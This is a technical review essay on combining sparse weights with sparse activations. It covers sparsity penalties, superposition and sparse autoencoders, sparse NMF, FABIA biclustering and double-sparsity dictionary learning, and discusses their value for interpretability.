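# Networks with Sparse Weights and Sparse Activations: What Has Been Tried and What It Does for Interpretability

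## Zeros in the weights and zeros in the activations

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming numbers (the activations) by a table of learned numbers (the weights), adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. In an ordinary network, almost all the weights and many of the activations are nonzero. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad, 2021) puts the share of active neurons in a typical layer at 50% to 100%. A network is sparse when most of its weights are zero (missing connections), most of its activations are zero (inactive neurons), or both.

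People want sparse models because they need less computation to run and may be easier to interpret. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) gives both motives in its opening pages. The second matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can follow. To trace how a dense layer produced one output, a person has to consider every input to that layer. With few connections and few active units, there is much less to trace. That does not necessarily make the network easier to understand, and much of the work on combining sparse weights with sparse activations measured only speed.

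### Counting the connections in one layer

A layer computes $y = f(Wx)$, where $x$ is the vector of inputs, $W$ has one row per output and one column per input, and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Weight sparsity means most entries of $W$ are exactly zero, and they stay zero for every input. Activation sparsity means only a few entries of $x$ (or of $y$, which is the next layer's $x$) are nonzero on any one input, and which ones are nonzero changes with the input. As Hunter and colleagues point out, an engineer can therefore work out the positions of the weight zeros in advance, while the hardware has to find the activation zeros for each input.

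The product $W_{ij}x_j$ contributes only if both factors are nonzero, so the fractions of operations that remain multiply. *Activity Sparsity Complements Weight Sparsity for Efficient RNN Inference* (Mukherji, Schöne and colleagues, 2023) gives the combined fraction as $\lambda_a\lambda_w$, where $\lambda_a$ is the fraction of active inputs and $\lambda_w$ is the fraction of nonzero weights. For example, a dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs uses 1,000,000 connections when all its inputs are active. If only 1% of the weights are nonzero, 10,000 connections remain, about 10 per input. If only 25% of the inputs are also active, those 250 inputs use about 2,500 connections.

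This assumes that which weights survive is independent of which inputs are active. Without that assumption, the answer could be anything from 0 to 10,000, since all the surviving weights might connect to the 250 active inputs, or none might. Mukherji and colleagues report numbers for a small recurrent language model that allow a rough check. Their activity-sparse model needed 6.4 million multiply-and-add operations before pruning (setting chosen weights to zero) and 1.2 million after they pruned 85% of the weights, compared with the 0.96 million that strict multiplication predicts. At 95%, the gap is proportionally wider, 0.5 million against 0.32 million, partly because activity became less sparse at high weight sparsity. The product rule is therefore a decent estimate, but it somewhat underestimates the number of operations at extreme sparsity.

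Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. If $W$ is fully dense and $f$ keeps only the ten largest outputs, the activations are sparse but the weights are not. If $W$ is instead the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, 999 of the weights in each row are zero, yet multiplying a dense input by $W$ leaves it unchanged. Training can also increase one kind of sparsity without much changing the other. *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 study that used the TensorQuant toolbox, compared image classifiers trained with a penalty that drives weights to zero against the same classifiers trained with a milder penalty. In CifarNet, the first penalty sharply raised weight sparsity in some layers but left activation sparsity mostly unchanged.

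Training can, however, link sparsity in the weights to sparsity in the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with mostly zero weights. They found that sparser weights led to sparser activations in the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and add to. They classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense because, although such a model sends each input through only some of its blocks, nearly all its weights are nonzero.

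### How to get exact zeros

The obvious measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector or matrix, but it is very hard to optimise. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains that finding the sparsest solution means going through all possible subsets of the variables. Choosing the best 10 weights out of 1,000 this way would take about $2.6\times10^{23}$ comparisons. Gradients don't help either, because a small change to a nonzero entry leaves the count the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

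The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute values, which one adds to the training loss with a coefficient $\lambda$. It is less obvious that this should produce exact zeros, as opposed to merely small numbers. The case of a single coefficient, which Bach and colleagues solve, shows why it does. Suppose the data alone would put the coefficient at $a$, and minimise

$$\tfrac12(a-w)^2+\lambda|w|.$$

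For positive $w$ the slope is $w-a+\lambda$, which vanishes at $w=a-\lambda$; this is a positive number only if $a>\lambda$. Negative $w$ is the mirror image. When $|a|\le\lambda$ there is no solution on either side, and the minimum sits at the corner of $|w|$, exactly at zero. Altogether

$$w^*=\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\,0),$$

an operation called soft thresholding. With $\lambda=1$, a coefficient of 0.6 becomes 0 and a coefficient of 3 becomes 2. A squared penalty $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ would give 0.3 and 1.5 instead. The squared penalty flattens out near zero and stops pulling, whereas the absolute value pulls with the same force all the way down. In several dimensions the same fact has a geometric form: the set of vectors with L1 norm below some bound is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and a solution that lands on a corner has zeros in it.

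The L1 penalty also shrinks the values it keeps, as when 3 became 2 in the example. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) lists this shrinkage among its reasons for dropping L1. In addition, the exact zeros occur at the minimum, and an algorithm approaching it may never produce them. Bach and colleagues warn that plain subgradient descent usually returns solutions that are not sparse. This is more of a problem for weights than for activations. A ReLU, the function $\max(u,0)$, outputs an exact zero whenever $u$ is negative, so a penalised ReLU unit easily reaches zero, whereas a penalised weight tends to stay near zero until someone sets it to zero.

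TopK enforces sparsity directly by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero, so L0 is at most $k$. AbsTopK ranks entries by absolute value instead. From $(0.2,\,-3,\,1.5,\,0.9)$ with $k=2$, TopK keeps 1.5 and 0.9, while AbsTopK keeps −3 and 1.5. Both leave the kept entries unchanged. The same method works on weights, by keeping the entries of largest magnitude in each matrix. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a failure mode of TopK on activations, in which a unit that stops being selected also stops receiving gradient and "dies".

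### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Inactive neurons make a network easier to interpret only if the active ones mean something. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) notes at the start that it would be very convenient if each neuron stood for one feature, a property of the input such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Some neurons come close, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The paper notes that both kinds often occur in the same layer.

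The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation: a network represents more features than it has units, by letting features share units. The toy model behind it is small enough to write down. It squeezes a vector $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m<n$ dimensions and tries to get it back,

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b),$$

with training that makes $y$ match $x$. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stands for one feature. Up to $m$ such directions can be perpendicular. Beyond $m$, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states the condition, they have to overlap.

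For example, three features can be stored in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, with $b=0$. Any two directions then have dot product $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is on, $W^\top h$ is $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, the ReLU removes the negative values, and the recovery is perfect. If the first two are on together, $W^\top h$ is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1)$, and interference between them makes both come out at half strength. Storing more features than dimensions therefore works well when features are rare enough that they are seldom on together, which is why *Toy Models of Superposition* ties it to sparse inputs. It also makes the units unreadable, because at least one of the two coordinates of $h$ has to respond to more than one feature.

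For large language models this remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and note that the methods designed to undo superposition can yield interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

The main such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network with one hidden layer that rebuilds a model's activations from a sparse code. Take a vector $h$ of $d$ activations from inside the model. In the ReLU version that Gao and colleagues used as their baseline in 2024,

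$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The code $z$ has $n$ entries, usually many more than $d$. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate for one feature. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the atoms, which together form the dictionary, and the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up the atoms of the active latents. The first term of the loss rewards accurate rebuilding and the second rewards a sparse code. Practitioners usually fix the atoms at unit length, since otherwise training could halve every latent, double every atom, and lower the L1 term without making the code sparser. The simpler TopK version sets $z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$ and drops the L1 term from the loss.

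The largest autoencoder in that 2024 paper has 16 million latents and works on the activations of GPT-4. Up to 90% of latents were dead in runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest autoencoder, which used them. Replacing $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$ inside GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy is also little evidence that the latents are meaningful. An infinitely wide autoencoder with $k=1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the whole space with latents, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the activations.

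### Why one kind of zero may not be enough

A standard SAE is activation-sparse and weight-dense. Each latent has $d$ weights coming in and $d$ going out, ordinarily all nonzero, and this causes trouble as soon as one asks how latents affect each other. Put one SAE at an early point of a model and another at a later point, with a matrix $W$ on the direct path between them. The influence of early latents on late ones along this path is

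$$V=W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(2)}\,W\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(1)},$$

and each entry of $V$ is a virtual weight. Even if $W$ is the identity, an entry of $V$ is the dot product of an encoder row with an atom, and in a crowded space two directions are hardly ever exactly perpendicular. With 32,768 latents on each side, $V$ has over a billion entries, nearly all nonzero. If 32 latents are active on each side, only 1,024 of these matter on a given input, so explaining one input is feasible. A description that holds for all inputs has to deal with the whole matrix, including the "interference weights" that Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard as a central issue for that larger aim.

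Sparse weights have the opposite weakness. Pruning a layer to 1% of its connections leaves fewer connections between the same units. If those units are polysemantic, the result is a short list of connections between units that have no single meaning. A permutation matrix, with one nonzero entry per row, is about as sparse as a useful matrix can be, but it only renumbers the units, so they are no easier to interpret.

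Some direct evidence also suggests that encouraging sparsity in activations alone can fail to remove superposition. Barez and colleagues describe the case of SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share, so that neurons with large inputs suppress the others. More neurons became interpretable, but superposition moved into the small activations, where the constraint was weak. The suppressed neurons still carried many features at low magnitude, and a later normalisation step could scale them back up.

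Leo Gao, first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, distinguishes three kinds of sparsity in a short post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity means that each feature is active only occasionally. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. People interpreting a network want circuit sparsity in its connections. Weight sparsity is a straightforward way to get it, but takes a great deal of compute. Another way is to use Jacobian SAEs, which train the autoencoder so that each latent affects few others.

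Gao adds that weight sparsity naturally implies circuit sparsity if one treats the model's own neurons and residual channels as the features. When the features are something else, the formula for $V$ shows that the connections between them can be dense even if $W$ is as sparse as the identity. This is why one would combine the two kinds of sparsity. Sparse activations are supposed to make the units meaningful enough to name, and sparse weights are supposed to keep the connections between them few, but it takes an experiment to find out whether either has its intended effect.

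### How researchers measure interpretability

Such experiments often use three measures. For an automated description score, researchers have a language model describe a unit in words, then grade the description by how well a model can predict the unit's activations from it. Circuit size is the number of connections left after pruning a network to the smallest part (the circuit) that still performs a task to a set standard. In ablation tests, researchers replace the activations of chosen units with a constant, often their average, and measure how much performance drops.

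All of these measures can mislead. In 2024 Gao and colleagues described a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly despite being far too broad, because the scoring method gave more weight to covering all the unit's activations than to excluding everything else. Circuit size doesn't measure whether the remaining units make sense. A careful study reports two kinds of ablation: silencing everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and silencing the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary. A circuit can pass both tests without being faithful, which would require the explanation to match what the whole model does internally. Gao and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that setting units to their average activation is an imperfect way to measure faithfulness.

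## Matrix factorisations with both factors sparse

The simplest learned network that can have both kinds of sparsity is a matrix factorisation. Take a matrix $X$ with one column per input, and look for two matrices whose product comes close to it, $X\approx WH$. For a single input $x$ this means

$$x\approx Wh=\sum_i h_i w_i ,$$

so $W$ holds the connections and $h$, the matching column of $H$, holds the activations. This is the decoder half of a sparse autoencoder: the columns $w_i$ are atoms and $h$ is the code. There is no encoder and no nonlinear function. An algorithm searches for $W$ and $H$ directly, improving each in turn to reduce the squared error $\|X-WH\|^2$.

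Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in either factor. If the columns of $X$ are photographs, with one row per pixel, each atom is an image, and atoms can only add light to one another. An atom that is bright in the wrong place causes an error that no other atom can cancel, which favours small atoms. Lee and Seung showed in 1999 that NMF on a collection of face photographs gives atoms that look like mouths, noses and eyes. The zeros are a by-product of the non-negativity constraint, and basic NMF has no setting for how many there should be. *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) added a setting for how sparse the factors should be.

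### Setting the sparseness of a vector

Hoyer measures the sparseness of a vector with $n$ entries by

$$\text{sparseness}=\frac{\sqrt n-L_1/L_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

with $L_1$ as before and $L_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. With $n=4$, the vector $(1,0,0,0)$ has $L_1/L_2=1$ and scores 1. For $(1,1,0,0)$ the ratio is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and the score is about 0.59. For $(1,1,1,1)$ the ratio is 2 and the score is 0. More generally, $k$ equal nonzero entries give $(\sqrt n-\sqrt k)/(\sqrt n-1)$, so in an image of 400 pixels a sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to about 23 equally bright pixels on a black background.

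Multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change the score, so shrinking an atom doesn't make it look sparser. But the score doesn't count zeros, and the vector $(1,\,0.01,\,0.01,\,0.01)$ scores 0.97 despite having none. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure because it doesn't depend on scale, but notes that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity.

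To impose a chosen sparseness, Hoyer's algorithm replaces a vector with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required $L_1$ and $L_2$. It keeps the original $L_2$ and calculates $L_1$ from the target sparseness. Then it shifts all the entries equally until their sum equals this $L_1$, spreads them away from their mean until $L_2$ returns to its original value, sets any negative entries to zero, and repeats these steps on the remaining entries. For example, $(4,3,2,1)$ has a sparseness of 0.17. With a target of 0.6, the first round gives $(4.54,\,2.79,\,1.04,\,-0.71)$. The algorithm zeroes the last entry, and the second round gives $(4.84,\,2.56,\,0.28,\,0)$, which is the final result. Small entries go to zero, as they do under soft thresholding, but here the largest entry grows because $L_2$ is fixed. In Hoyer's tests, the algorithm never needed more than 10 rounds, even for vectors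 with 10,000 entries.

The full method takes a gradient step on $W$ and applies this projection to each column, then does the same for each row of $H$. The user can constrain either factor, both or neither. A sparse row of $H$ means that few inputs use that atom. This isn't quite activation sparsity, because a particular input could still use many atoms even though the average input uses few.

Transposing $X$ swaps the roles of $W$ and $H$, so mathematically either factor could be called the "weights" or the "activations". Which one should be sparse depends on the data. Hoyer gives the example of a doctor analysing a table of symptoms by patients. Most diseases are rare but each can cause many symptoms, so she would constrain $H$ to be sparse and leave $W$ unconstrained. For images, he suggests making both sparse, because each object appears in few images and covers a small part of each.

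### Which constraint produced the parts

Although the method allows both constraints at once, each run Hoyer reports constrains only one factor. The main test used the ORL face collection, whose photographs are less well aligned than those in Lee and Seung's CBCL collection. On ORL, plain NMF gives atoms that look like whole ghostly faces. With the sparseness of the atoms set to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, they changed from whole faces to local patches.

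The CBCL runs are more informative, because Hoyer also tried constraining the other factor. When he constrained the sparseness of the atoms (the weights) to 0.8, they came out as local parts, much as in plain NMF. When he instead constrained the rows of $H$ (the activations) to 0.8 on the same photographs and left the atoms free, the atoms became whole faces.

The two constraints conflict when the atoms must together cover every pixel. If each atom covers 23 of 400 pixels, a face that fills the frame needs at least 18 active atoms. If only two atoms may be active, at least one has to cover half the face. With a fixed number of atoms, a factorisation can have small atoms or few active atoms per image, but it can have both only if the data are mostly zeros.

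Sparse codes were the better choice on a third data set, small patches of natural scenes. Plain NMF represents these with round blobs. Hoyer constrained the rows of $H$ to a sparseness of 0.85, left the atoms free, and got oriented edges and lines, which resemble features found in the early visual system.

Hoyer judged all these results by eye. He printed the atoms as pictures, and a reader can see that one set looks like parts of faces and another doesn't, but there is no score and no list of true parts to compare with. The Signal Processing and Speech Communication Laboratory's *Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) with L0-sparseness constraints* (2011) limits the number of nonzero pixels directly, to 10%, 25% or 33% of each atom. It also relies on pictures, presenting its ORL atoms next to Hoyer's without a score.

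Such parts may not be the true ones. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, had given restrictive conditions under which plain NMF recovers the true parts. They treat the atoms as the edges of a cone that has to contain all the data points and stay within the region where every coordinate is non-negative. In general many cones fit, but only one does if enough pixels are exactly zero in enough images, which puts those data points on the boundary of the region. Their synthetic image collections satisfy this condition because each part has pixels of its own and the parts appear in all combinations. Photographs of faces probably don't, since eyes and mouths don't appear in all combinations with everything else absent. A sparseness constraint selects one of the cones that fit, which may not be the correct one.

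### FABIA: a few genes in a few samples

Gene-expression data are closer to the case where both factors can be sparse. The matrix $X$ now has one row per gene and one column per tissue sample, and each entry records how active the gene is in that sample. After standardisation most entries are noise around zero, so the components don't have to account for every entry. Biologists look for biclusters, which are sets of genes that behave alike in only some of the samples. A gene or a sample may belong to several biclusters.

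Hochreiter, Bodenhofer and colleagues (2010), in *FABIA* (for Factor Analysis for Bicluster Acquisition), treat this as a factorisation in which every component is sparse on both sides. Write $r_i$ for the $i$-th row of $H$. Then

$$X=\sum_i w_i r_i+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose $w=(1,0,2,0)$ and $r=(0,3,1)$. Their outer product is zero except in the block formed by genes 1 and 3 and samples 2 and 3, which is the bicluster. In those two samples, gene 1 has the values 3 and 1, and gene 3 has the values 6 and 2. The block would include every gene if $w$ were dense, and every sample if $r$ were dense. A component that uses 10% of the genes and 10% of the samples is nonzero in only 1% of the table, so a person can check it entry by entry.

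To make both matrices sparse, FABIA puts a Laplace prior on every entry of $W$ (which Hochreiter and colleagues call the loadings) and $H$ (the factors). The prior's density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|w|}$, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Its negative logarithm is $\sqrt2|w|$ plus a constant, so it acts as an L1 penalty. The variant FABIAS keeps the Laplace prior on the factors but uses Hoyer's projection on the loadings.

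The fitted entries are usually small rather than exactly zero, so the user sets thresholds to decide which genes and samples belong to a bicluster. Under the Laplace prior, a threshold of 1.5 on factors scaled to unit size assigns about 6% of the samples to each bicluster.

For the simulated test, Hochreiter and colleagues planted 10 biclusters in each of 100 noisy data sets with 1,000 genes and 100 samples. Each bicluster had 10 to 210 genes and 5 to 25 samples. They paired the biclusters that a method found with the planted ones and scored each pair by the Jaccard index, the number of shared matrix entries divided by the number in either. They then divided the sum of the scores by the number of biclusters in the larger set, found or planted, so that both missing and surplus biclusters lowered the final score.

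They also used three real data sets, on breast cancers, tissue types and lymphomas, in which earlier work had sorted the samples into classes. They scored only the sets of samples on these. One competitor, MFSC, is Hoyer's method with both factors constrained. According to the software manual, Hochreiter's *FABIA* (2013), this version drops the non-negativity requirement. Another competitor, Plaid, models the table as a sum of overlapping blocks without a sparsity constraint.

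| Method | Planted biclusters | Breast cancer | Tissue types | Lymphoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABIA | 0.478 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| FABIAS | 0.564 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| MFSC (Hoyer's constraints on both factors) | 0.057 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Best variant of plaid | 0.083 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The MFSC row is the most relevant to the question of two sparsities, because MFSC was sparse in both factors and still recovered almost none of the planted biclusters. Hochreiter and colleagues observed that it explained the data well, but with biclusters of equal size that didn't match the planted ones. Fixing the sparseness of every component in advance would produce equal sizes, but this can't be the full explanation for the poor result, because FABIAS projects its loadings in the same way and had the best score. Unlike MFSC, FABIAS also has a flexible prior on the factors and an explicit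 model of the noise.

FABIA's lead on the planted data probably overstates its advantage, since the simulations follow the same multiplicative model that FABIA assumes. The margin is much smaller on the real data, and plaid did better on tissue types. The comparison has no version of FABIA with only one sparse factor, so we can't tell how much the second one contributed.

### A later test

Nicholls and Wallace (2021), in *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, ran FABIA and seven other algorithms (one of them in two versions) on data from a different simulator, mostly with 20 planted biclusters. Although FABIA's prior favours sparsity, few entries in its raw matrices were exactly zero. Many of the biclusters it returned contained every gene and every sample, and the biclusters within a run were nearly identical, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.90.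 They became distinct only after Nicholls and Wallace set all entries below 0.01 to zero, which reduced the overlap to 0.04.

Even with this help, FABIA scored 0.21 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The best method, SSLB, scored 0.366 in Nicholls and Wallace's results table (0.336 in their text). SSLB also uses sparsity-inducing priors, but adapts their strength to each bicluster, so some biclusters can be dense. These figures are not on the same scale as the earlier 0.478, because Nicholls and Wallace chose a stricter score. *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques* (Padilha and Campello, 2017) had pointed out undesirable properties in the scores that earlier comparisons used.

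Most of the algorithms recovered dense biclusters better than sparse ones, which is unsurprising because a small block contains less signal. This is inconvenient because Nicholls and Wallace expect the sparse biclusters to be the biologically interesting ones and the dense ones to reflect things like age and sex.

They also tested genes and samples together on real data, using a mouse collection in which each of 106 genes had been knocked out in about 20 samples. For each knockout, they took the bicluster that best matched its samples and checked whether the bicluster's genes shared a known pathway with the missing gene, as a good algorithm's should. FABIA passed for 24% of the knockouts on a reduced version of the data and 33% on the full version. nsNMF, a relative of Hoyer's method, scored highest, at 53% and 48%, but partly because some pathway categories are very broad. In one run, 145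 of its 200 biclusters were enriched for one pathway, "Metabolism".

Sensitivity to the random seed is another reason for caution. FABIA's biclusters from two runs with different seeds had an average similarity of only 0.25, the lowest of all the methods. If a component disappears when the seed changes, a plausible interpretation of it may describe only an accident of the initialisation.

### Why a component is easy to read

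Individual components are still readable. In a drug-design project, Hochreiter and colleagues used FABIA on 95 samples of cancer cells treated with various compounds and found four biclusters. The samples in one of them all came from the last column of the laboratory plate, where the wells dry out. The genes in another were largely ones involved in cell division, which is plausible for a compound that stops cells dividing without killing them. These biclusters could be interpreted because each row and column of the table was a gene or sample that already had a name and a record. Face atoms are readable for the same reason, since each pixel has a known place in the picture and a viewer can recognise twenty pixels around a mouth as a mouth.

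Sparse weights are readable here because the coordinates they use are readable. If we rotate the data, replacing $X$ with $QX$ for a rotation matrix $Q$, then $QW$ and the old $H$ fit the new data exactly as well as before, since rotation preserves distances. The codes are just as sparse, but each atom now generally mixes many coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the atom $(1,0)$ into $(0.71,\,0.71)$. An atom can also be sparse in the rotated coordinates and still mean nothing to a reader, because each of those coordinates is a blend of genes.

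If a neural network's neurons are polysemantic, sparse atoms help to interpret its activations only when someone first finds better coordinates than the neurons to write them in. The double-sparsity model takes roughly this approach, with each atom combining a few patterns from a fixed, known set.

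## Dictionary learning with sparse atoms and sparse codes

Individual pixels are easy to interpret, but it takes most of the pixels in a small patch to describe an edge or a texture. A few cosine waves can often approximate the same patch, which is why JPEG compression uses them. Cosines and similar fixed patterns are also fast to compute with, but they don't adapt to the kind of image. A learned dictionary does, but it is an unstructured table of numbers, which makes it slow to apply and large to store.

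Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, combined the two. They had trained an unrestricted dictionary on 100,000 patches of natural images with K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm, and noticed that its atoms looked very regular although nothing in the training required this. They guessed that each atom was itself a sum of a few simpler patterns. Their model is

$$x\approx\Phi A z .$$

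Here $\Phi$ is a fixed base dictionary, for example of cosines. Each column of $A$ defines one learned atom as a combination of at most $p$ base atoms. The code $z$ has at most $t$ nonzero entries, which select the learned atoms used for one input. The learned weights in $A$ are therefore sparse, and so are the activations in $z$.

If $\Phi$ is the identity matrix, the atoms are sparse over pixels, as in Hoyer's factorisation. If $\Phi$ holds cosines, the atoms are sparse only in the cosine coordinates, and the dictionary $D=\Phi A$ is usually dense because each atom is nonzero at nearly every pixel.

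### A worked example

Rubinstein and colleagues denoised two-dimensional images using patches of 8 × 8 pixels, 100 base atoms, 100 learned atoms and $p=6$. Each base atom is a horizontal cosine times a vertical one, with ten frequencies in each direction. The learned part of the dictionary has $100\times6=600$ coefficients, plus a record of which base atom each one multiplies. An unrestricted dictionary of the same size has $64\times100=6{,}400$ coefficients.

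Suppose a code has 4 active atoms. Then $Az$ has at most $4\times6=24$ nonzero entries, so the patch is a sum of at most 24 cosines. Without $A$, a sparse-coding algorithm would have to find up to 24 cosines directly, and such algorithms commonly fail when the answer has that many terms. Fitting 24 cosines would also capture more of the noise. Fitting $t$ atoms to $N$ pixels keeps about $t/N$ of the energy of white noise, which is 38% for 24 cosines and 6% for 4 learned atoms.

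The matrix $A$ helps because it rules out most combinations of cosines. There are about $8\times10^{22}$ ways to choose 24 cosines from 100, but only 3.9 million ways to choose 4 learned atoms from 100.

### Sparse K-SVD

The obvious way to get a sparse $A$ is to train an ordinary dictionary first and then approximate each finished atom with a few base atoms. In simulations, such dictionaries performed poorly, since a freely trained atom need not be close to any sparse combination. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore keep $A$ sparse throughout training. Their algorithm, Sparse K-SVD, looks for

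$$\min_{A,Z}\|X-\Phi AZ\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad \|z_i\|_0\le t,\quad \|a_j\|_0\le p,\quad \|\Phi a_j\|_2=1,$$

where $X$ has one training patch per column, $Z$ has the matching codes, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ is L0. It alternates between improving the codes and improving the atoms.

To improve the codes, the algorithm holds $A$ fixed and finds a sparse code for each patch, usually with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). OMP picks the atom that best matches the patch and subtracts the fit. It then picks the atom that best matches the remainder, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats until it has $t$ atoms.

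It then goes through the atoms one at a time. For atom $j$:

1. Collect the patches whose codes use atom $j$, and subtract the contribution of all their other atoms. The remainders, which atom $j$ should explain, form the columns of a matrix $E$.
2. Take the coefficients with which these patches use atom $j$, and scale them to a vector $g$ of length 1.
3. Find a recipe $a$ with at most $p$ nonzero entries that makes $\Phi a g^\top$ as close as possible to $E$.
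4. Rescale $a$ so that $\Phi a$ has length 1, and recompute the patches' coefficients as $E^\top\Phi a$.

The third step looks expensive, because $E$ has 64 numbers for every patch that uses the atom. But since $g$ has length 1, expanding the squares gives

$$\|E-\Phi a g^\top\|^2=\|Eg-\Phi a\|^2+\|E\|^2-\|Eg\|^2 ,$$

and the last two terms don't depend on $a$. It is therefore enough to find a sparse code for the single vector $Eg$ over the base dictionary, which OMP can do. This vector is a weighted sum of the remainders, in which a patch counts for more if it uses the atom heavily. If 1,000 patches use the atom, the problem shrinks from 64,000 numbers to 64.

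Both steps of the algorithm are thus sparse coding. The first codes the patches over the learned atoms, and the second codes the learned atoms over the base atoms. Zhu, Liu and McClellan (2017), in *Joint Seismic Data Denoising and Interpolation with Double-Sparsity Dictionary Learning*, call the algorithm's name "a bit misleading" because it updates atoms by sparse coding rather than by the low-rank approximation used in K-SVD. The problem isn't convex, so alternating between the two steps can settle on a dictionary that isn't the best one.

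### Speed, storage and overfitting

Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method by removing artificial noise from CT scans. They compared fixed cosines with dictionaries trained by K-SVD and Sparse K-SVD. All three used sparse codes and differed only in the atoms. Fixed cosines correspond to setting $A$ to the identity, with one nonzero entry per column, while K-SVD doesn't limit the number of nonzero entries. The experiment therefore varies the sparsity of one factor while keeping the other sparse, a kind of comparison that was missing for FABIA.

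The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, for one of the two scans, an ankle. Higher is better, and an increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. The two-dimensional runs used the 600-coefficient dictionary from the worked example. The three-dimensional runs used cubes of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels, 1,000 atoms and $p=16$.

| Data | Noise (standard deviation) | Fixed cosines | K-SVD | Sparse K-SVD |
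|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-D slices | 10 | 39.25 | 39.70 | 39.45 |
| 2-D slices | 50 | 30.15 | 30.43 | 30.48 |
| 3-D volume | 10 | 40.91 | 41.24 | 41.22 |
| 3-D volume | 50 | 33.07 | 33.48 | 33.85 |

The sparse atoms made the results a quarter of a decibel worse on slices with little noise and about a third of a decibel better on the volume with heavy noise. These differences are small, but Sparse K-SVD was 10 to 20 times faster than K-SVD across all noise levels. On the volume at the higher noise level, K-SVD took 84 minutes including training, and Sparse K-SVD took a little over 5.

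Small dictionaries gain much less, because the extra time per nonzero entry offsets most of the saving. On the computer that Rubinstein and colleagues used, multiplying by a sparse matrix took about seven times as long per nonzero entry as multiplying by a dense one. By their formula, applying the sparse 64 × 100 dictionary takes the equivalent of 11,280 operations, compared with 12,800 for a dense dictionary of that size.

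The better results at high noise probably come from reduced overfitting. In a separate test, Rubinstein and colleagues trained dictionaries on 10,000, 30,000 or 80,000 noisy cubes and measured the error on 20,000 clean cubes from elsewhere in the scan. With few training cubes, K-SVD soon needed very few atoms to code the training data, but it did worse on the clean cubes because its atoms had partly fit the noise. The sparse dictionaries were much more stable. Those with 8 nonzero entries per atom began to fall behind as the training set grew, but those with 16 or 24 kept improving and stayed ahead of K-SVD. With far more data, K-SVD might have overtaken them.

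### Trainlets

Cosines work well as a base only for small patches, because each one fills the whole patch and they become inefficient when the patch is large enough to contain several separate things. *Trainlets* (Sulam, Ophir and colleagues, 2016) replaced them with wavelets, which are short oscillations at many positions and scales. Ordinary wavelets cause errors at the borders of a small image, because the usual methods treat the image as though it repeated or dropped to zero outside the frame. Sulam and colleagues instead built wavelets for a larger area and cropped them to the patch.

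They also switched to online training, because Sparse K-SVD has to code the entire training set before each round of updates, which is impractical with millions of examples. Their algorithm takes a small batch, finds its codes, and moves $A$ a step down the gradient. It then applies AbsTopK to each column of $A$.

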